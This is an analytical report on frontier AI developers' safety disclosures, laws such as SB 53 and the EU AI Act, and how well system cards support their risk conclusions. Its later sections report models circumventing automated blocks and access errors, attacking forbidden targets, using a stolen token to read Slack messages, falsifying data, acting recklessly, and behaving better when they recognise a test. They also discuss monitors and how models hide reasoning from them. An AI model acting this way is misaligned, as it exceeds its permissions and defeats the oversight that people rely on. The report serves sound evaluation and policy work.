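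Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A company would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones. It would describe the tasks the internal models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It would also report misalignment tests and whether it had tried to make a model fool its monitors. Finally, it would disclose who has access to the internal models and which uses it forbids.

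They suggest that companies give the public high-level summaries, and give regulators or trusted third parties the details that could help competitors or attackers. Companies would update key benchmark scores every 90 days, or sooner after a major internal update. These disclosures would also cover models already on sale if the company uses them for sensitive internal work.

### What the law requires

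California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that these developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Smaller developers in this group need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and no safety results.

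A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize in its report its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

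The law therefore covers loss of control, but the summaries cover assessments made under the developer's own framework. A company with a vague framework and a short summary might comply while telling readers little. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the act aligned only partially or vaguely with the principles it was compared against, and questioned whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

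The EU's AI Act requires more evidence than California's law, but less of it is made public. The Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025, which requires a safety framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, alongside risks from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the model report must also describe how the developer uses the model in its own development and oversight work. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still binds companies that do not sign.

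New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must register from November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) and WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026).

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | RAISE Act |
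|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| For the public | Safety framework and transparency report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Safety framework |
| For the regulator | Summaries of internal-use risk, by default every three months; serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Full framework and model report; serious incidents | Reports on internal-use risk; serious incidents within 72 hours |
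| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | In public summaries: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Include trade secrets and public safety |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
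| Status in October 2026 | In force | Duties in force since August 2025; power to fine from August 2026 | Not yet in effect |

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts something must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. This is useful because readers can at least tell a redaction from a test that never took place. The law's penalty may be hard to apply, since Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

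All three laws deal with risks from internal use, and Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report format meant to satisfy them all. In California these reports are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The public may therefore learn least about internal use, when a developer's own knowledge of its new model is most limited.

### Should every capability paper discuss catastrophic risk?

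The laws apply to a few large developers, but some people want a norm that anyone who publishes an advance in AI capabilities should discuss how it could contribute to catastrophe. *Atomist or Holist?* defends impact statements in general, arguing that researchers can no longer assume their work will benefit the world and that a statement can explain a technology to non-specialists. The NeurIPS experiment gives this some support. Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement even though very theoretical work could opt out, and 16% of surveyed authors sought outside help.

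The same experiment is the best evidence for critics who expect perfunctory paragraphs. But Ashurst and colleagues trace much of the weakness to the design of the rule, which offered little guidance, no standard of quality and few reasons to make an effort. The rule also lasted only one year. STREAM tries to avoid this problem by replacing vague prompts with specific ones. It is easy to write an uninformative paragraph on "how the test was developed", but much harder when the question is whether someone independent reviewed the answer key.

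Other critics worry that authors who have run no relevant tests can only speculate, which may frighten or reassure readers without good reason. This is a fair objection to confident predictions, but not to admitting that nobody tested for a danger. Authors can also label speculation as such and keep their conclusions within the evidence, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

The objection about present harms is partly about values. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* that talk of hypothetical future dangers diverts attention from existing harms such as exploited workers and concentrated power. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential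 risk raised concern about it without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is reassuring about public opinion, but the study did not test whether attention to existential risk affects how companies divide their safety staff's time or what authors cut to meet a conference's page limit.

Requiring every capability paper to discuss safety is difficult to defend. A paper on a slightly faster training method may have nothing specific to add about catastrophe, and a compulsory paragraph would probably resemble the weaker statements of 2020. The case for a requirement is much stronger for a report on a new frontier model, because the developer has evidence that nobody else can collect. It is also strong for any paper that claims a model is safe, whatever its size.

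### A checklist for an adequate report

For a model well behind the frontier, a comparison with a stronger model that others have already assessed may cover much of this. A report on a frontier model should contain:

1. The version tested, how it differs from the released version, and which safeguards were active.
2. For each catastrophic risk in the company's framework, the threat, the test, the result with its uncertainty, and a meaningful comparison.
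3. How hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, including by getting around safeguards.
4. Evidence on misalignment that separates what the model can do from what it is inclined to do, and considers whether it recognised the tests.
5. How the company used the model internally before release, and how closely people supervised it.
6. What outside testers examined, what access and time they had, and where they disagreed with the company.
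7. What the company left out and why, including tests it did not run, and who independent has seen any withheld evidence.
8. A conclusion no stronger than the evidence, the result that would have changed it, and its effect on the decision to release.

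## How much do the reports of 2025 and 2026 cover?

By June 2026, the flagship reports of the five large US developers all described tests for misuse, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They all included some tests for misalignment too, but this testing was newer and ranged from two standard benchmarks to a chapter of more than 20 pages. Several leading Chinese developers, and Mistral in France, had published neither kind of test for their best models. These findings cover only whether a report includes a test, so a weak test counts as much as a strong one.

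### The same seven companies, counted three times

The best evidence on flagship models is in the grading sheets of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) and its two previous editions, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers on safety. For one leading model per company, the sheets list the dangers that the developer says it tested for. This makes them more useful here than the grades, which combine whether a company ran a test with how good a panel of experts thought the test was.

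| Danger tested | July 2025 (7 companies) | December 2025 (8 companies) | July 2026 (9 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Automation of AI research | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Misalignment | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Seven companies are in every edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Alibaba joined in December 2025 and Mistral in 2026. The sheets record no such tests for either newcomer, so the table also compares the same seven companies across editions.

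Two companies account for the whole increase. xAI reported tests on weapons, hacking and deception for Grok 4, after reporting nothing for Grok 3. Meta added tests on AI research and misalignment with its 2026 model, Muse Spark. The 2025 figures slightly overstate Meta's coverage, because Meta said in its Llama 4 card that it had tested for weapons and hacking risks but gave no results.

DeepSeek and Z.ai stayed at zero throughout, although Z.ai said that it ran its final safety evaluations on the same version of GLM-5 that it released. It did not describe those evaluations. Its technical report also gave GLM-5's score on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software. Anthropic uses CyberGym as evidence about cyber risk, but Z.ai presented its score as an achievement. The Future of Life Institute did not count the score as a risk assessment, though readers could still learn something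 about hacking risk from it.

The institute bases its sheets on what companies publish and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered in 2026, and it cannot verify most of what they say. In its summary, the institute also praises Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with a sheet that has nothing on the subject for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

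### Misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published results on biology, chemistry and hacking for the models in the 2026 edition. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons.

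Judging by those numbers, biology gets more attention than chemistry. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had run no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's tests also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

The reports cover manipulation less consistently. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants to see how well Gemini could change people's beliefs, and Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on simulated campaigns to suppress votes and polarise a population. The institute found no manipulation tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. For Muse Spark, it recorded only some tests, under cybersecurity, of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information).

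The largest gap in misuse testing is that none of the nine flagship reports included a trial measuring uplift with human participants. Such trials existed for some of the companies' earlier models. Anthropic ran two with Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories included Gemini 2.5 Pro in a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with either AI help or only the internet. For the 2026 flagships, readers had to infer uplift from question sets, simulated tasks and expert opinion.

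### Misalignment

By July 2025, only three of the seven companies had reported anything on misalignment, each in a very different way. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 ran to about 30 pages and covered topics including hidden goals, self-preservation and sabotage. In its card for o3, OpenAI relied on Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). Google reported five tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could get around oversight and seven of whether it understood its own situation. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these tests measured what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do.

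A year later the number had risen to five, but the differences were still large. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reviewed episodes from training, tested the model's ability to carry out covert tasks, audited its behaviour and monitored its use inside the company. OpenAI reran coding work from its staff's traffic with GPT-5.5 to look for misaligned actions. It reported that the model was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier ones but found nothing severe. Meta's 21 pages on loss of control covered Muse Spark's inclinations, how reliably people could monitor it, and whether it would sabotage AI research or copy itself out of the company's control.

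xAI used two benchmarks on Grok 4.1, one for deception and one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It reported that the model did worse on both than its predecessor. This was a candid result, but it came from a very narrow set of tests, and a yes-or-no count puts xAI level with Anthropic. If a report had to include tests of scheming or sabotage to qualify, the total for the 2026 edition would be four companies out of nine.

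Misalignment tests are also less closely tied to release decisions. A biology result usually determines whether a model crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's framework sets no formal threshold for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and treats it as a subject for research. Google has thresholds for misalignment but calls the area exploratory, and has not said how much of this risk it would accept. Anthropic and Meta did publish overall judgements. Anthropic rated alignment risk from Opus 4.7 "very low", and Meta rated the risk of loss of control from Muse Spark "moderate or lower".

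### The flagship reports side by side

The next table uses the 2026 sheets, which cover documents published up to 3 June. Its page counts are approximate because they come from the page ranges that the Future of Life Institute cites for chemical, biological and cyber tests.

| Developer and model | Misuse domains | Pages on weapons and cyber tests | Misalignment tests | Outside testers before release |
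|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology, chemistry, cyber, influence campaigns | 16 | Covert abilities, behavioural audits, monitoring in training and internal use | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biology, chemistry, cyber | 14 | Deception, conduct of coding agents, monitoring of written reasoning | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK government institutes |
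| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology, chemistry, radiological, nuclear, cyber, manipulation | 6, in the report on Gemini 3 Pro | Stealth, awareness of its situation, legibility of written reasoning | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Biology, chemistry, cyber | 35 | Misaligned inclinations, monitoring, sabotage, self-copying | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio |
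| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology, chemistry, cyber | 2 | Benchmarks for deception and sycophancy | None specified |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | 0 | None | None |

Google's row depends on a companion document because the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covers these risks briefly and refers readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for details. Google DeepMind also changed the model after its final round of safety evaluations, although it described the changes.

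The outside testers mostly ran their own tests on a model or helped the company design tests. None of the nine companies reported hiring anyone independent to check whether its own dangerous-capability evaluations were accurate and well interpreted. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the company complies with its safety framework.

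All the US developers in the table have since released newer models or have them in restricted use. Documentation has probably changed most at xAI, because it published fuller material with Grok 4.6.

### Why page counts mislead

In its July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute measured the length of developers' cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini had 31.5, Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17, and Meta's for Llama 4 had 14.5.

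Anthropic's card was almost four times as long as OpenAI's. But the institute counted 36 pages on severe risks in Anthropic's card, or 30% of the document, and 16 in OpenAI's, or about half. Google gave 8 of its card's 17 pages to these risks, and Meta gave one page. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1 had no safety evaluations. Zhipu's 12.5-page report on GLM-4 had one page on safety.

Companies also divide their material across documents differently. Google put further results on stealth and situational awareness in a separate 45-page paper, and Anthropic published a 25-page report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Counting these would more than triple Google's total but raise Anthropic's by only a fifth. Format also affects the count, since Llama 4's card is a web page and the institute got 14.5 pages by printing it from a browser.

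Length is still useful at the extremes, because two pages on weapons and hacking leave little room to describe test methods. But Meta's 35 pages on these subjects in 2026, compared with Anthropic's 16, do not mean that Meta ran twice as many tests or better ones.

### Late and missing reports

Counting what companies eventually published can hide how long people used a model before its report came out. Three cases from 2025 show this delay. Critics said that late reports like these broke the promises companies had made to the White House and in Seoul.

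Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short first model card on 16 April. It explained that the model was still a preview. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. That report came out in June, about twelve weeks after the public first had access, and gave more detail on the tests of hacking and AI research.

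Google's policy has a practical justification, since a preview may change so often that a long report would soon be out of date. But that is a weak reason to delay the safety results. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from a preview as easily as from a finished product, and Google could have published the short card with the model instead of waiting until April.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said the model was "not a frontier model" and so did not need a separate card. Two days later it released o3, a more capable model, with a full card.

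This explanation has some merit, because if a company has tested a stronger model and found it safe enough, a weaker one is unlikely to give more help with a weapon. The argument is much less convincing for misalignment, because a less capable model can still be more deceptive than a more capable one. Readers also had no definition of "frontier model" to check the claim against. In May, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with test results for several models, including GPT-4.1. According to the Future of Life Institute, the hub covers harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and how models rank conflicting instructions. It therefore filled part of the gap on misuse, but left out dangerous capabilities and most of what matters for misalignment.

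xAI's delay was longer than Google's first one. The Future of Life Institute had found no model card for Grok 3, and no safety evaluations in the post that announced it. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the card that the institute later used has the date 20 August in its file name, six weeks after the launch. The card gave results on biology, chemistry, hacking, deception and persuasion, but it did not place the model in any risk category or cover AI research. The card for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, the day xAI launched that model, so the company had at least fixed the timing.

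Delays like these would now be riskier for a large developer in California, because SB 53 requires it to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a model.

### 857 Chinese releases

Flagships are a small share of the models developers release. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a much wider count for Chinese companies. The Indian Express reports that the firm examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

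SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of these releases, or 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1% of all the releases, had the result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure that did not meet the definition.

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about a specific release. They did not count general statements that a company had trained or evaluated its models for safety. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but that statement includes no result for any particular model.

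Under this broad definition, a result could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. A release with only one toxicity score therefore counted, and at most 31 releases had a test for weapons or hacking risks. The count gives almost no information about misalignment, which neither outlet lists as a category.

The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's results to its other sizes and versions, so a developer that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest scores one out of eight, even though the tests may tell users something about the smaller versions. The total also includes 116 research models and 741 meant for products. Arab 48 reports that SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name and divide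 their models differently. SemiAnalysis also stressed that companies may have run tests without publishing them.

For these reasons 3.6% is a poor estimate of how often a Chinese developer discloses safety results for its most important models. SemiAnalysis provides better evidence, having found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This agrees with the Future of Life Institute's sheets on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, although those cover only one model per company in each edition.

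The Indian Express points out that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers. The 3.6% figure is a share of all Chinese releases, so it can't be compared with the five out of five US companies that test their flagships for misuse. A US count under the same rules would have to include every release since 2021, including small models and minor updates. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 would both count as having no result at launch. The US share would very likely be higher, because the leading companies publish system cards for most major launches, but how much higher is unknown.

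### Transparency in general

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a broader survey of companies in both countries, though it has less to do with safety. It is the third edition of a Stanford project that scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

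Some of that fall comes from changes in the survey. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was the first edition to change the indicators, and it raised the standard for several kinds of disclosure. It also added DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), whose average score of 21.5 lowered the overall average. The new indicators may also explain part of the drops at Meta and Mistral, whose own scores aren't affected by the added companies.

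The index is also a weak guide to coverage of misuse and misalignment, because much of it concerns training data, computing power and how people use the models. A company could gain many points by documenting its data without having any test for deception. Companies disclosed least about data and computing. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in any edition, but it is not among the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute chose mainly for the capability of their models.

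The index does help show how much companies differ under broadly similar conditions. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. Similarly, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety terms in model cards vary more with the developer than with a model's popularity.

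## Does the evidence in the fuller reports support their conclusions?

The fuller reports support conclusions about danger better than conclusions about safety. A developer can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once. To show that a model lacks the ability, or has no harmful inclinations, the developer has to argue from tests that found no sign of them, and this argument often has gaps.

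### From a test score to a risk level

A developer usually assigns a model a risk level in four steps. It describes a threat, chooses a test to stand in for the threat, compares the model's score with a threshold, and declares the level. The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows all four steps.

The threat is a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI hypothesizes that such a person mainly lacks laboratory skill, particularly the unwritten knowledge that experts pick up through practice. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions on laboratory work. For three of them, the threshold was the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile.

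| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, from 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54%, from 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4%, from 12 PhD experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

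OpenAI counted three of the four scores as above the threshold and treated Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution. Only two scores would be above it without the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI's count is the more cautious one, and readers can check it because the card gives both figures.

Each step can still go wrong. If a novice's main obstacle is getting materials, good answers about protocols are weak evidence of danger. The threshold can also be unreliable, because the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of two or three of them.

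The tests for the next level, "Critical", measure the threat less directly. OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, so it tested whether the model could predict things like which mutations would appear in a virus that infects bacteria. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. But OpenAI acknowledged that the bacterial virus was not directly relevant to the threat, and that it had found it difficult to set thresholds for three of the tests. It set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

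A test score can overstate or understate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but in one task it failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra scored zero, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%. Because Astra is the stronger model, this result is a reason to doubt the test.

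The evidence for Astra's "Critical" rating in cybersecurity is much more direct. OpenAI asked the model to break into a widely used browser, while its experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack on a version that lacked some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating system. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from a few targets, but this is a small step compared with the one in biology.

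Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target in tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents. The targets also differed, so the setup may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, a reader with only Irregular's results could easily have concluded that Astra was below the Critical level.

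### How fully three reports described their tests

Readers can check these steps only if the developer describes them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They chose some of the most detailed reports of that spring, so reporting across the industry is probably worse than what they found.

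For most tests, two of the three researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first marking of the Gemini report. Before finalising their judgements, the researchers sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally at least partly, including eight in full. Individual tests met far fewer. Counting partial credit, OpenAI's best-described test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. OpenAI's reporting also varied between tests, and its long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22.

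Google, OpenAI and Anthropic left out different things, so each could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others. All three used a version of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved a score, but omitted the human experts' scores. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but omitted confidence intervals. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had turned another test from multiple choice into open questions, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests.

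None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

Reed and colleagues helped write the standard they applied, and they accept that reasonable people could mark some criteria differently. They left out trials with human participants and open-ended attempts to provoke harmful behaviour because STREAM doesn't cover them, so the comparison excluded some of the companies' evidence.

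### Thresholds without reasons

A company can describe a test well and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website on AI companies' safety practices, examined such conclusions in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main complaint is that the companies rarely explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

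In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or beat the experts, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation (the point where a test is too easy to measure further progress). OpenAI did not explain why, given these results, it judged that o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help.

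Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. As evidence, Google gave scores on six multiple-choice tests, but did not say whether a model that outperformed human experts would still be safe. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds, and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic could not rule out dangerous abilities in Opus 4, so being less capable than Opus 4 does not show that a model is safe.

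Stein-Perlman found similar problems in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to cause concern, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be concerning. He criticized Google less because its reported hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though it had not explained its thresholds either.

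One reader of the post defended the high thresholds by arguing that current tests do not require a model to remember things over long periods or to learn on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use to a real attacker. This is a sensible argument for setting a threshold above expert level, but a company should make such an argument in its own report, where specialists can dispute it.

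OpenAI's Astra card addresses part of the criticism by giving numerical thresholds for the biology tests and reporting where those thresholds came from. The weaker point is now how OpenAI chose the thresholds for the Critical level.

### What ten failures can show

Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous task ten times and fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes such a run just 5% likely. For *n* attempts without a success, it is:

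*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a model that succeeds about once in four tries. An attacker who tried such a model ten times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Readers need to know the number of attempts to judge whether a report that the model failed every time is reassuring or nearly worthless.

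Small samples also make it hard to judge how well safeguards work. In a commentary on the GPT-5.5 system card, Mowshowitz (*GPT 5.5*, 2026) notes that OpenAI's classifier caught 20 of 21 cases (95%) of seriously misaligned behaviour. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 79%. When OpenAI added borderline cases, for a total of 63, the classifier caught only 69%.

More attempts don't help if the testers' setup is poor. Ten runs with the same broken tool will all fail for the same reason, so they are not independent, and even a thousand failures only show that the model rarely, if ever, succeeds under those conditions. Stein-Perlman gives several examples of how much elicitation matters. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then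 recalculated to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic got 0.21 from an older Claude model on a set of research tasks where METR had got 0.51.

He calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples also don't show that the models were dangerous. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests couldn't support it.

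Readers need a human baseline to interpret a model's failure rate. If skilled people also fail a task every time, it may be too hard to reveal worrying progress. If novices with a search engine succeed half the time, a model that fails adds nothing to what they can already do.

### Alignment claims in the cards of 2026

Stein-Perlman left alignment tests out of his critique because Anthropic said at the time that its safety case did not depend on them. These tests matter more now. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) was a poorer guide to its behaviour than Sol's had been, but said the alignment results made it confident about releasing Astra.

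In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated reviewer has just blocked one of the model's actions. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In a second test, the model meets an obstacle such as an access error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra did in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have learned the answers. OpenAI devised a third test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In this test, the model faces a nearly impossible hacking problem with a tempting target outside the permitted area. Sol attacked that target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

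OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to put down to chance. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

A policy brief from Stanford HAI suggests asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol matches its tests quite well. But doing better than Sol, which attacked forbidden targets in more than half of the runs, doesn't show that Astra is aligned enough. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that zero observed attacks do not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

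The caveats were less prominent on launch day. The "better aligned" item in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not mention that the model might have recognised the tests. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of that possibility and of other limits on its alignment evidence.

Anthropic's cards cover a wider range of questions. The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, included sabotage, evaluation awareness and model welfare. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. It also disclosed that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its study of the model's internal workings indicated that the model is aware at the time that these actions are wrong. Such evidence is valuable because it does not depend on what the model writes.

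Google's public evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to assess because the details are in the Gemini 3 Pro documentation: a model card, a longer report and a supplement on methods. The Gemini 3 Pro card states that the model reached no critical capability level, but Samadi (2026) argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that this means little to readers who haven't also read the longer report. Google's tests of stealth and situational awareness measure ability, so a low score would be reassuring whatever the model is inclined to do.

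### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it detects a test than in ordinary use. Apollo Research tested Astra before release and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. In its summary of the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports better results than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also significantly more mentions of being tested than in earlier models. Some of Sonnet 5's improvement could therefore come from detecting the tests.

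A low rate of misbehaviour across all runs can hide a high rate in the runs that a model doesn't recognise as tests, but only if there are very few of those. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised half of its runs as tests and falsified nothing in those, its rate in the other half would be 0.34%, which is still low. But if it recognised 99% of its runs, its rate in the rest would be 17%.

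Testers do not know how often models suspect that they are being tested. They can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 does not always put this awareness into words. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is helpful, but it cannot remove the tasks in which a model suspected a test without saying so. Astra also writes down much less of its reasoning when told that a monitor is reading it.

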